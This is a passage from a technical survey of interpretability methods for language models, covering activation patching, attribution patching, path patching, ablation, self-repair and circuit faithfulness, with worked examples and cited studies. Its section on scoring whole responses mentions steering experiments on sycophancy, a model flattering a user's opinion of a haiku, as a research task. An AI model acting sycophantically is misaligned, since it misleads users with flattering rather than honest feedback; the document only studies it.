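Copying clean activations into the corrupted run, as Nanda did here, is called denoising. In noising, the researcher runs the clean prompt, overwrites an activation with one from the corrupted run, and measures how much worse the answer gets.

Researchers usually put the results on a scale where the corrupted run scores 0 and the clean run scores 1:

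score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted).

Suppose the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John" is 2 in the clean run and −2 in the corrupted run. If denoising one head raises the difference from −2 to 1, the score is (1 + 2) / (2 + 2), or 0.75. If noising the same head lowers the difference from 2 to 1.6, the score is (1.6 + 2) / 4, or 0.9, so the patch has removed only a tenth of the effect. The results can differ because denoising tests whether the head is enough to restore the answer, while noising tests whether the head is necessary for it.

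A middling score can be misleading. Nanda points out that on a symmetric pair like this one, a patch that breaks the model and makes every token equally likely brings the logit difference to 0, and so scores 0.5. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the score of each answer separately. *Test, then Route* (2026), a study of how models follow conditional rules, similarly counts a patch as having flipped the answer only if the two possible answers still have a combined probability of at least 0.30.

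### Logit difference, probability and KL divergence

The score above uses the logit difference, but researchers also use the probability of the correct answer or the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The KL divergence compares the model's whole output distribution P with its distribution in the clean run:

D(P_clean ‖ P) = Σ P_clean(t) ln [P_clean(t) / P(t)],

where the sum runs over all tokens t. It is zero when the two distributions are the same, so a helpful patch reduces it.

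These readouts can rank the same components differently. Suppose that in the corrupted run the logit is 2 for "Mary", 4 for "John" and 5 for all other words, treated as one token. In the clean run, the logit is 4 for "Mary" and 2 for "John", and the logit for other words is still 5. The table compares the effects of patching two imaginary components, one that lowers the logit for "John" by 2 and one that raises the logits for both names by 2.

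| Effect of the patch | Lowers "John" | Raises both names |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised logit difference | 0.50 | 0 |
| Gain in the probability of "Mary" | 0.010 | 0.055 |
| Reduction in KL divergence | 0.18 | −0.47 |

The component that raises both names looks five times as important when measured by probability, although it doesn't help the model choose between them. It doesn't change the logit difference. It looks harmful when measured by KL divergence, because it makes "John" the most likely word and moves the output further from the clean run.

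Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found a case in GPT-2 small where patching missed a head because the readout was probability. Earlier work had identified two heads that push the model away from the correct name. In the corrupted run, the correct name had an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. Patching one of the two heads lowered it by 0.022, which was most of the possible drop but less than the 0.027 they required for detection. They detected both heads when they used the logit difference as the readout.

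Probability also exaggerates effects where it changes steeply with the logit. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. They recommend computing several readouts and trusting the logit difference most when the readouts disagree.

### Corrupting a prompt with noise or with another word

A corrupted run can also be made by adding random noise to a prompt's embeddings. Meng and colleagues did this in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), using a method they called causal tracing. They took 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL could complete, such as the location of a landmark, and added Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject's name. The noise had three times the standard deviation of ordinary token embeddings, and they repeated each run with ten different noise samples.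 They then restored clean activations one at a time.

The correct answer had an average probability of 27.0 per cent in the clean runs. In the corrupted runs, restoring the single most effective activation at the last token of the subject's name raised the average to 19.5 per cent. When the researchers restored MLP outputs, several neighbouring layers at a time, the effect at that token peaked in the early and middle layers. They proposed that these layers retrieve the fact.

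Noise is convenient because it needs no second prompt. The alternative is to replace the subject with a similar one of the same token length, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on GPT-2 XL, using 145 pairs of factual prompts and windows of five MLP layers. They found the same clear peak near layer 16 with noise, but it almost disappeared with replacement. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

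The choice of readout also changed the result. With noise corruption and probability as the readout, the total effect at the subject's last token was 1.74 times the total at its middle tokens. With the logit difference as the readout, the ratio fell to 0.77, so the middle tokens had the larger total effect. The claim that the last token is special therefore depends partly on how researchers measure the effect.

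Patching several layers together also raised the peak. When Zhang and Nanda patched each MLP layer alone and added up the effects, no single layer had a much larger effect than the others. The peak from joint patching was 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the peak from these sums. The layers may do more together than separately, or joint patching may block corrupted information that would otherwise enter between them. In either case, the peak reflects the effect of patching the whole window of layers, not the effect of the layer at its centre.

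Noise does not always give the higher peak. On addition and subtraction in the larger model GPT-J, replacement gave a peak up to four times as high. More importantly, Zhang and Nanda found evidence that a run corrupted with noise may not work like a normal run. The circuit for indirect object identification contains heads called name movers, which attend to the correct name and copy it to the output. On clean prompts, they gave that name an average attention weight of 0.58. When the researchers swapped one name for the other, the heads attended just as strongly to the new correct name. When they added noise, the heads split their attention between the two names, with weights of 0.26 and 0.21.

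The noise had removed information and disturbed the mechanism that uses it. Restoring the heads that normally direct the name movers recovered the full logit difference after replacement (a score of 1.04), but only half of it after noise (0.49). Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, and it comes from one circuit in a small model, but it is a good reason to prefer replacement.

The choice of which words to replace also affects the results. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second mention of the giver's name, they found at most one of the three name movers. When they changed the first mention and the other person's name, they found all three with almost every combination of methods. Changing the second mention shows how the model determines which name to give, while changing the other two shows where it copies the names from. A researcher who tries only one corruption can miss heads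 essential to the task.

Zhang and Nanda recommended corrupting prompts by replacing tokens rather than adding noise, measuring effects with the logit difference rather than probability, and patching single layers before windows of layers. They tested only denoising, on models of up to 6 billion parameters. Their main recommendations still hold three years later, and *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) describes the normalised logit difference as standard. Researchers have added checks such as the probability threshold in *Test, then Route*, and some now corrupt each prompt in several ways. For example, *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) asks a model how many times a letter occurs in a word, then changes the letter, the word or both.

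Replacement works only if the two prompts have the same number of tokens, so that each position in one run has a counterpart in the other. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) had to exclude two of its four kinds of corruption from its patching experiments because they added or removed tokens. Real users' messages differ in length even more, so this requirement is a serious obstacle for studies of personalisation.

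### Path patching: changing one connection

Patching a head changes the input to every later component. If patching head A changes the answer, A may act on the output directly or only through a later head B. Path patching distinguishes these possibilities by changing only what B receives from A.

Wang and colleagues used the method in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) to find the circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. They saved the activations from an original prompt and an altered one. They then ran the original prompt with A's activation from the altered prompt, holding all other heads at their original values, and recorded what B would now compute. Finally, they ran the original prompt again with B's recorded activation and measured the logit difference.

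Holding the other heads fixed blocks any route from A to B through a third head. The MLPs still respond to the change, so a route through an MLP counts as part of the connection. To measure A's direct effect on the answer, the researcher uses the final residual stream as the path's endpoint instead of B.

Path patching finds structure that ordinary patching misses. Zhang and Nanda concluded from their own incomplete results that Wang and colleagues could not have found the whole circuit without path patching. But models have many more connections than components. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023), by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, extends the method from single connections to general claims about which paths matter.

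### Attribution patching: estimating every patch at once

Each activation patch needs its own run, so patching every small component of a large model is impractical. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate in *AtP* that a 1,024-token prompt produces 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model.

Attribution patching, which Nanda introduced, estimates all these effects together. If M is the readout, such as the logit difference, and a is an activation, the estimated effect of denoising is

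effect ≈ (a_clean − a_corrupted) · ∂M/∂a,

with the gradient ∂M/∂a taken in the corrupted run. The gradient gives the change in M for a tiny change in the activation, and the formula multiplies it by the size of the actual change. If a neuron's activation is 1 in the corrupted run and 3 in the clean run, and the gradient is 0.4, the estimated effect is 0.8.

The method needs one run on each prompt and one backward pass, which calculates the gradients for all activations together. Nanda estimates that this is about 30,000 times faster than patching every head at every position in GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy used the same approach to discard unimportant connections, and found circuits better than earlier automated methods did.

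The formula assumes that M changes linearly as the activation moves from one value to the other, which is more plausible for small changes. In GPT-2 small, Nanda found the estimates good for the outputs of single heads and most layers, but poor for the residual stream and the first MLP.

Gradients can underestimate a patch's effect on attention, because attention weights close to 0 or 1 barely respond to small changes in the match scores. Suppose a head attends to two positions, and the first position's score is 6 higher than the second's. The first position then gets a weight of 0.998. If a patch lowers the gap by 8, from 6 to -2, the weight falls to 0.119, a change of 0.88. The gradient before the patch predicts a change of only 0.02.

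Kramár and colleagues found many such errors among the queries and keys of Pythia-12B. They also found them where direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. If a component's direct effect is 1.00 and its indirect effect is −0.90, the total is 0.10. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by a tenth, as −0.99, reduces the estimated total to 0.01. In both cases the formula makes an important component look unimportant. This is worse than the opposite error because researchers normally check the highest-ranked components by patching them, and would never check these.

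They corrected the attention problem by recalculating the attention weights exactly and using gradients only for the rest of the network. To address cancellation, they removed the gradient through one layer at a time and averaged the absolute values of the resulting estimates.

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) found that errors remain large even for whole heads and neurons, and that most of the error comes from how the later part of the network responds. They proposed adding a second-order term, ½ δᵀHδ, where δ is the change in the activation and H describes how the gradient changes. For large patches, they divided the change into steps and applied the correction at each one. The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

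| Task | Model | Attribution patching | Corrected, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | 18.1% | 3.0% |
| Indirect object | Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8% | 3.5% |
| Choosing a later year | GPT-2 small | 44.1% | 23.3% |
| Choosing a later year | Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5% | 6.5% |
| Recalling a fact | Gemma-2-2B | 51.7% | 40.7% |
| Recalling a fact | Llama-3.1-8B | 53.2% | 48.7% |

The correction removes most of the error on indirect objects but little of it on facts. The tasks are not strictly comparable, because Zhang and Wang swapped names in the indirect-object prompts but put a random token into the others, which is probably a larger disturbance. One head in the indirect-object circuit of GPT-2 small ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by the uncorrected estimate, so a researcher who patched only the top 20 heads by that estimate would have missed it.

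A remedy that needs less computation is to measure a few effects exactly and use the errors this reveals to correct the other estimates. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that the error for a given component tends to recur from prompt to prompt. Using errors measured on other prompts, they reduced the error in estimated average effects on a factual task by 75 to 79 per cent.

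Researchers still need to check attribution patching's estimates on each new model. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared them with activation patching results in two models that control robots. The correlation was 0.946 in one model and 0.089 in the other.

### Scoring a whole response

The readouts so far depend on one token, but adapting an answer to a user can change its tone, length and content over hundreds of tokens. *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues, 2026) extends patching to such cases by comparing two complete responses.

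They take a pair of prompts, such as a request to answer "What is truth?" in prose and the same request for verse, and save the model's response to each. They then run the prose prompt with one head's activation from the verse prompt and calculate

log P(verse response) − log P(prose response).

The researchers feed the model each saved response, instead of having it generate new text, and add up the log-probabilities of the tokens. This gives a logit difference for whole texts. Calculating the full effect would also mean subtracting the same quantity for the unpatched model, but that quantity is the same for every head, so it does not change their ranking.

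The study ranked the heads of three models with 10 to 14 billion parameters on three tasks (verse, refusal and sycophancy), with 50 pairs of prompts for each. In the sycophancy task, the user loves or hates a haiku and asks for criticism. To test the rankings, the researchers steered each model by changing the activations of its top-ranked heads, then checked whether its new responses had the desired property. A response counted as a success only if another language model gave it top marks for the property, relevance and fluency.

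Averaged over models, tasks, steering methods and settings, the success rate was 0.40 for heads chosen by either activation patching or attribution patching, 0.34 for heads chosen with linear probes, 0.27 for random heads and 0.26 for heads chosen by zero ablation. Patching thus had a modest advantage on average, but not in every case. With one steering method, probes did much better than patching on verse in Qwen-14B (0.45 against 0.20).

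Sycophancy is the closest of the three tasks to personalisation, because its prompts differ in what the user thinks, but it has the weakest evidence for particular heads. Steering a random 3 per cent of the heads could succeed on all the original prompts. On a separate dataset, where experts state opinions, steering the selected heads worked only 10 to 30 per cent of the time, compared with 40 to 80 per cent for refusal. On some models and tasks, steering every head worked as well as steering the selected ones. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues have a usable score for long responses, but successful steering is not strong evidence that the selected heads normally carry the user's opinion.

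### Patching between two models

Developers can also personalise a model by training it further on a user's writing or preferences, which changes the weights rather than the prompt. To study the effect, researchers can run the original and tuned models on the same text and copy activations from one into the other. The inputs then match token for token, which avoids the problem of unequal prompts, but the models must have the same architecture.

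Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, did this with Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. The study used 80 pairs of responses from a dataset in which people had marked one response as better. It replaced one layer's activations in the original model with those of the tuned model, and measured the change in

log P(preferred response) − log P(rejected response).

Patching increased this difference, with the largest effects in the middle layers. A regression selected only layer 8 of 16. Chaudhury concluded that preference tuning acts through a narrow part of the network.

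The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The regression coefficient for layer 8 was negative, so a larger difference between the models at that layer went with a smaller gain from patching. Copying only four principal components of the tuned activations had as much effect as copying all of them. An effect produced by so few components may have little to do with the content of the responses, though Chaudhury takes it as a sign that the preference is simple. The comparison also does not isolate preferences, because the tuned model had learned to follow instructions in general. The preferences came from many annotators rather than one user.

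A layer's activations contain the results of all earlier layers, so copying them at layer 8 also copies the effects of everything the tuned model did in layers 0 to 7. A peak in the middle may therefore only mark the point where enough of that work has accumulated and the original model can still use it. *Representational Inertia* (2026) supports this reading. It finds that tuned models can still process the original model's activations from the middle layers, and that inserting them restores the original behaviour.

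Patching particular positions gives a more precise result. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares original and tuned versions of two models as they process a text and the tokens after it. In OLMo 2, the score under study was −0.12 for the original model and −0.50 for the tuned one. Copying the tuned model's activations at the text positions into the original model did not transfer this difference at any layer. Copying its layer 12 activations at the positions after the text moved the original model's score to −0.50. Tuning had apparently changed how the model used the text rather than how it represented it.

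For the second model in that study, the same kind of patch pushed the original version's score to −0.48, far past the tuned version's score of −0.04. Combining the two versions produced an effect that neither has alone. A sensible check is to patch in both directions and compare each result with the scores of both unpatched versions.

Even a clean result shows only where a learned difference between two models takes effect during a run. To find where training stored that difference, *Weight Patching* (2026) proposes copying the weights of individual components, rather than their activations, from one model to the other.

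## Why ablation and patching can give different answers

Denoising tests whether a component is sufficient for a behaviour, while ablation and noising test whether it is necessary. A component can pass one test and fail the other, even in a network small enough to work out by hand.

### Two heads and a neuron

Suppose that two attention heads each output 1 on a clean prompt and 0 on a corrupted one. Call their outputs a and b. A neuron in a later MLP computes n = ReLU(a + b − 1), where ReLU turns negative numbers into 0, so n is 1 only if both heads output 1. Two networks use these parts differently:

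- In the "either" network, the logit difference is −2 + 4(a + b − n), so one head is enough for the right answer.
- In the "both" network, the logit difference is −2 + 4n, so the right answer needs both heads.

| Experiment | Logit difference, "either" network | Logit difference, "both" network |
|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt, no change | 2 | 2 |
| Clean prompt, one head ablated | 2 | −2 |
| Clean prompt, both heads ablated | −2 | −2 |
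| Corrupted prompt, no change | −2 | −2 |
| Corrupted prompt, one head patched | 2 | −2 |
| Corrupted prompt, both heads patched | 2 | 2 |

Ablating one head changes nothing in the "either" network, and patching one head changes nothing in the "both" network. A researcher who used only one of these methods would conclude that neither head matters in one of the networks.

Heimersheim and Nanda describe these arrangements as OR and AND gates. In real models, redundant heads behave like an OR gate, and a head that depends on an earlier head's output behaves like part of an AND gate.

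Ablation and denoising disagree here because ablation tests a head while the other head is working, and denoising tests it while the other isn't. The choice of replacement value can't explain the disagreement, because ablation sets a head to 0, which is also its value on the corrupted prompt, so noising would give the same results as ablation.

### Measuring the interaction

In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) express this gap as a separate term:

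effect of noising = effect of denoising + interaction.

The interaction is how much a component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model. In the "either" network, noising one head has an effect of 0 and denoising it has an effect of 4, so the interaction is −4. In the "both" network, noising has an effect of 4 and denoising has an effect of 0, so the interaction is +4.

The interaction disappears if the later part of the network is linear. Otherwise, its maximum size depends on how much changing the prompt alters the component, how much it alters everything that bypasses the component, and how sharply the later computation curves. Vig and colleagues used prompts that differed by a single word, which explains why they found that direct and indirect effects in GPT-2 roughly added up to the total effect.

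Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads by each effect. In GPT-2 small, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.996 when the prompts differed only in whether a noun was singular or plural. On indirect object identification, the correlation was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, but 0.509 when it contained three unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with unrelated names was 0.15.

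Using similar prompts makes the methods agree, but it can also hide part of the circuit. The four induction heads help to detect the repeated name. None of them ranked among the top 26 by noising when the names were swapped, but one ranked second when the names were unrelated.

Each method also misses particular kinds of heads. One name mover had the largest denoising effect of all 144 heads (2.58) but ranked only 12th by noising, with an effect of 0.29. All nine heads that help detect the repeated name ranked in the top 26 by noising, but only one did by denoising.

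Patching one component at a time can't fully reveal how two components interact. Testing whether head B has the same effect after a change to head A takes four measurements:

T = Y(both changed) − Y(only A changed) − Y(only B changed) + Y(neither changed),

where Y is the logit difference. If T is zero, B's effect carries over. When a researcher patches only A, B responds to the change, so measuring "only A changed" requires holding B at its original output.

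Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, made these measurements in GPT-2 small. They used the name movers as B, and heads that steer the name movers away from the repeated name as A. In the median case, T was only 2.6 per cent of B's typical effect, though in a typical run it reached 17 per cent for the worst single state.

This small figure is consistent with the large interactions above because Kadu and colleagues tested one pair of heads at a time and fixed B's output, which blocked the main route by which A influences B. Their result means that once both heads have produced their outputs, the combined effect of those outputs is close to the sum of their separate effects.

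### The dissociation theorem

Ablation and patching can disagree even when there is no interaction. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves this for an idealised model in which the components' contributions simply add up:

F(x) = F₀(x) + Σ αᵢ(x)vᵢ,  s(x) = ψ(F(x)) + b.

Here F₀ is the part of the computation that the researcher does not alter. Component i adds a fixed direction vᵢ, multiplied by a number αᵢ(x) that depends on the prompt x. The linear function ψ and the constant b turn the total into a score, and the sign of the score decides the answer.

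Let βᵢ = ψ(vᵢ), the amount that one unit of component i adds to the score. Take a prompt x_A with a positive score and a prompt x_B with a negative one. The two interventions change the score on x_B by

- patching component i from x_A: βᵢ[αᵢ(x_A) − αᵢ(x_B)]
- ablating component i: −βᵢαᵢ(x_B).

Patching measures the difference between a component's values on the two prompts, while ablation measures its value on one of them, so either effect can be zero when the other is large. If αᵢ is 5 on both prompts, patching has no effect, but ablation changes the score by −5βᵢ. If αᵢ is 5 on x_A and 0 on x_B, ablating the component on x_B has no effect, but patching in its value from x_A changes the score by 5βᵢ.

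Khemais also constructs a case in which patching any one component flips the answer but ablating it does not. In the smallest version, the score is α₁ + α₂, and both terms are 1 on x_A and −0.5 on x_B, so the scores are 2 and −1. Patching either component raises the score on x_B to 0.5, which flips the answer, while ablating either one raises it only to −0.5.

The pattern is the same as in the "either" network, but the cause is different. Noising and denoising each change the score by 1.5, so they agree. Ablation and patching disagree because ablation compares the component's value with zero, while patching compares it with the component's value on another prompt. The theorem follows by simple arithmetic if we accept the model, but it specifies exactly what each experiment measures.

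In a real transformer, deleting a head also changes what later components add, starting with the MLP in the same layer. Khemais derives the resulting error for one head and that MLP. Ablating only the MLP produces no error, but ablating the head produces an error with one part proportional to the head's deleted contribution and a remainder that grows at most with the square of that contribution. The derivation gives the exact error in the score only when the layer feeds directly into the output, so it does not cover how later layers respond.

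Khemais tested the theory on small transformers trained to look up values in a list of key-value pairs. A marker indicated whether the query was a key or a coded version of one, which the network had to decode first. In one network, patching the output of a single MLP flipped 85 per cent of answers and on average moved the score slightly past its target (a recovery of 1.04). Yet ablating the same MLP's weights left 57 per cent of answers correct.

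In another network, ablating one head made the network wrongly decode 93 per cent of the plain queries, though it still answered 96 per cent of the coded ones correctly. When Khemais also ablated the same layer's MLP, the network instead failed to decode 98 per cent of the coded queries and answered nearly all the plain ones correctly. Even the kind of error an ablation causes can therefore depend on what else the researcher removes.

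Across 39 ablations, the additive model predicted the network's answers less well when the measured interaction was larger (a rank correlation of −0.83). A cut-off that separated good predictions from bad in the first 14 ablations failed on the full set. A large interaction is therefore a useful sign that the additive model may predict poorly, but nobody yet knows how small the interaction must be for the predictions to be reliable.

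### Self-repair

Later layers can also compensate for an ablated component. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) gave a 7-billion-parameter model factual prompts and replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the answer than before. The compensation was only partial, at about 70 per cent of the lost contribution according to Heimersheim and Nanda.

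Researchers measure self-repair by comparing a head's direct effect, which is what its output adds directly to the correct token's logit, with the drop in that logit after they ablate the head. If a head adds 0.5 directly and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later parts of the model have compensated for the other 0.3.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measured self-repair for single heads on a million tokens of ordinary training text, and found it in many later heads across several families of models. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes the model overcompensated, so that ablating a helpful head raised the logit of the correct token.

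Layer normalisation can cause some self-repair without any backup component. It divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head's output usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and scales up what remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this could account for 30 per cent of self-repair. The effect is especially strong with zero ablation, where it can be enough on its own to increase the correct logit.

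The best-known backup heads are in the circuit for indirect object identification. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that removing the circuit's three main name movers lowers the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads increase their direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and backup heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

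Testing heads one at a time in the intact model can't distinguish a backup head that does nothing there from an irrelevant head. The study therefore ablates each head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the name movers, and ranks heads by how much their effect grows. This ranking scored 0.94 at identifying the known backups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.67.

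The researchers then removed the name movers but held the eight highest-ranked heads at their original outputs, so those eight could not compensate. This lowered the logit difference by another 0.90, compared with 0.27 when they held eight random heads. The evidence is weaker outside this circuit. In twelve tests on four mechanisms, the ranking had an average correlation of only 0.12 with how much each head compensated.

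Even the list of backup heads depends partly on the ablation method. Four of the eight known backups behave much like name movers. Earlier work ablated the name movers using average activations. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues instead used activations from individual corrupted prompts, three of these four backups had about the same effect as before the ablation. Some heads labelled as backups may therefore be ordinary contributors that work alongside the name movers.

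### States the model never produces

Like zero ablation, patching can put the network into a state that no prompt would produce, so its effect may come from the intervention and not from the model's usual computation. Patching a whole head gives it an output it has produced before, though that output may never occur together with the network's other activations. Patching only part of an activation can create a vector that no prompt would produce, whatever the other activations are.

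For example, suppose that all natural activations lie within a circle of radius 1 around zero. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both in the circle, but patching the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside it. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that some patches will leave the natural region unless it is a box aligned with the coordinates. They also found that three common methods produced activations measurably different from natural ones: adding the average difference between two classes, replacing activations with sparse autoencoder reconstructions, and swapping a learned subspace between runs.

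Such differences are harmless if they lie in directions that later layers ignore. A toy network from the same study illustrates a harmful case. Its inputs have four coordinates, and it assigns an input to class A if any of three ReLU units is active.

| Class | Natural activations |
|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) |
| B | (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) |

The third unit computes ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄), which is 0 for all four activations. Other units recognise class A. To turn B into A, a researcher adds the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to a B activation. The first B activation becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the network now assigns it to class A. But the only active unit is the third, which plays no part in recognising unmodified A activations. The experiment appears to confirm the researcher's account of the network, although the answer changed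 for an unrelated reason.

One remedy is to move the patched activation to the nearest point between natural activations of class A, which in this example is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). The third unit is then inactive and the answer no longer flips, which shows that the earlier flip was a false result. However, this point is the average of the two natural A activations, and the network does not assign it to class A. As with mean ablation, an average of natural activations can be unnatural.

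Grant and colleagues add a training penalty to methods that learn which subspace to swap. The penalty pulls patched activations towards natural ones with the intended properties. On a 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty brought patched activations closer to natural ones without lowering the method's accuracy. In a small artificial task, the penalty also helped the learned subspace work on classes outside its training data. The researchers caution that this closer match does not guarantee that the patch avoids pathways the model does not normally use.

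*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score responses, instead checks activations after patching. It fits a Gaussian to each component's natural activations and flags any patched activation more than 2 units from the mean, with the units scaled to the activations' normal variation. It treats a flagged patch as suspect if its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference in output.

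Neither threshold is reliable by itself. A typical draw from a 768-dimensional Gaussian lies about 28 units from its mean, so the software would flag almost every natural activation of that size unless it rescales the distance. A large effect may also be genuine. Researchers would do better to set the distance threshold using held-out natural activations and to repeat any suspect patch with other source prompts.

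### What a faithfulness score measures

Researchers face all these problems at once when they test a whole circuit, because they usually ablate everything outside it. The circuit's faithfulness is the share of the original logit difference that remains:

faithfulness = logit difference with only the circuit intact / logit difference of the full model.

Wang and colleagues obtained a faithfulness score of 87 per cent for the indirect-object circuit. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) tested the same circuit with other reasonable methods and obtained scores from below 0 to above 100 per cent.

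The score depended on how the ablation was done. Ablating only the connections outside the circuit gave much higher scores than ablating whole heads outside it, as Wang and colleagues had done. Using activations from other prompts instead of average activations as replacements lowered the score, and so did ablating at every token position instead of only those that the circuit left out. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections at specific positions, the median score was well above 100 per cent, although this method best matches the original description of the circuit.

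Even the order of averaging can change the result. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has a difference of 2 on both. Dividing the circuit's average difference by the full model's gives 2/2.5, or 80 per cent. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 50 and 200 per cent, which average to 125 per cent. The first method does not show that the circuit's difference is too small on the first prompt and too large on the second.

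Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation method partly defines the task. They examined a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, in which one connection carried only information about token positions. This connection counts as part of the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys the information, but not under patching from a prompt of the same length, which leaves the information unchanged. Three automated methods for finding circuits had scored imperfectly on this model, but all scored perfectly once the reference circuit and the search used the same kind of ablation. In a language model, zero ablation similarly tests for the components that make the model output a name at all, while mean ablation tests for those that choose the right name.

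Vaidyanathan and colleagues have since explained some of the strange scores through interactions between heads. In GPT-2 small, ablating the 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit raise the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but lower it by 1.08 when the circuit is ablated. A faithfulness score measures their effect only when the circuit is intact.

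A better score does not always mean a better circuit. *Conditional Co-Ablation* compares how the full model and a circuit respond to losing the name movers. For a circuit without backups, the gap between the two responses was 0.47. Adding the eight heads that the paper's method ranked highest reduced it to 0.24. A simpler method, which picks the heads with the largest effects after the name movers are gone, reduced it to 0.18. But the effect of removing the simpler method's eight heads was much less similar to the effect of removing the known backups, so that method had reduced the gap with heads that do other work.

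### Where to intervene

Researchers often want to change a behaviour as well as explain it, and the component with the largest patching effect seems the obvious place to intervene. Some evidence for this choice comes from steering experiments by Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, in which heads chosen by patching did better on average than random ones. Patching also directly tests one kind of control, because a patch that flips the answer shows that the component can change it.

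That test is much less informative about how to remove a behaviour. Patching the MLP in Khemais's network could flip most answers, but ablating it left more than half of the answers correct. The three name movers are central to the indirect-object circuit, yet ablating them lowers the logit difference by only 11 per cent. To suppress the behaviour, a researcher also has to disable the backups, which can look unimportant in the intact model.

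Patching can also identify a later component while missing an earlier one that it depends on. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron detects the combination. Restoring the neuron alone restores the answer, because its clean activation already reflects the head's output. Restoring the head alone does not when "Peace" is also corrupted. Denoising therefore finds only the neuron, although a researcher who wanted to change how the model handles "Nobel" would need to find the head.

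To change a model permanently, a researcher also has to find the weights to edit, which is the purpose of *Weight Patching*. Khemais's theory predicts the effect of ablating a given set of components but doesn't show how to choose a set that produces a desired effect. Researchers therefore still have to try the intended intervention on several candidate sets, including some that patching ranked low, and check for side effects on other tasks.

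## What synthetic tasks supply to these methods

Researchers wrote prompts specifically for nearly all the experiments described so far, because each step of activation patching requires data with properties that ordinary text rarely has.

### What patching needs from its data

The two prompts should differ in only one factor. If they differ in several, the copied activation carries all these differences, and the researcher can't tell which one changed the output. The prompts should also have the same number of tokens and the same kind of word at each position.

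To calculate a logit difference, the researcher has to know the right answer to each prompt, and the answers should be single tokens or at least begin with different tokens. The model also has to answer both prompts correctly most of the time. If it only guesses, the clean and corrupted runs have nearly the same logit difference. The normalised score divides by the gap between them, so a tiny accidental change can look like a large effect. Ablation does not need a matched second prompt, but it still needs a known answer and a model that can do the task.

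Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built *MIB*, a benchmark for localisation methods, around these requirements. They fixed the counterpart of every prompt in advance and used only names that are a single token in all their models. When they looked for arithmetic circuits, they left out two models that split numbers into separate digits. GPT-2 small got 92 per cent of the indirect-object prompts right but, as in Huang's tests, could not add, so there is little point in looking for an addition circuit in it.

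A researcher might want to find the components that detect a British parent in an ordinary chatbot message, such as "My lad's got his GCSEs coming up and he won't revise. Any ideas?" An American version would have to replace "lad", "GCSEs" and "revise" together, and the new words may take up a different number of tokens. Unlike a synthetic task, neither message has a right answer, let alone one that fits in a single token. The model may not adapt to the user until the fifth sentence of its response, where it suggests trying past papers. It may also adapt in some responses and not others, so the researcher doesn't know in advance whether there is a reliable behaviour to locate.

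Researchers can relax some of these requirements. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, for example, scored whole responses instead of single tokens. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) studies anchoring, the tendency of a number mentioned earlier to pull a later estimate towards it. Anchoring has no obvious pair of right and wrong answers, so the researchers chose a numerical readout and checked that it tracked the model's behaviour before looking for components. A study of personalisation needs the same check, because a readout that is easy to compute may miss the adaptation a user would notice.

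### Names and random tokens

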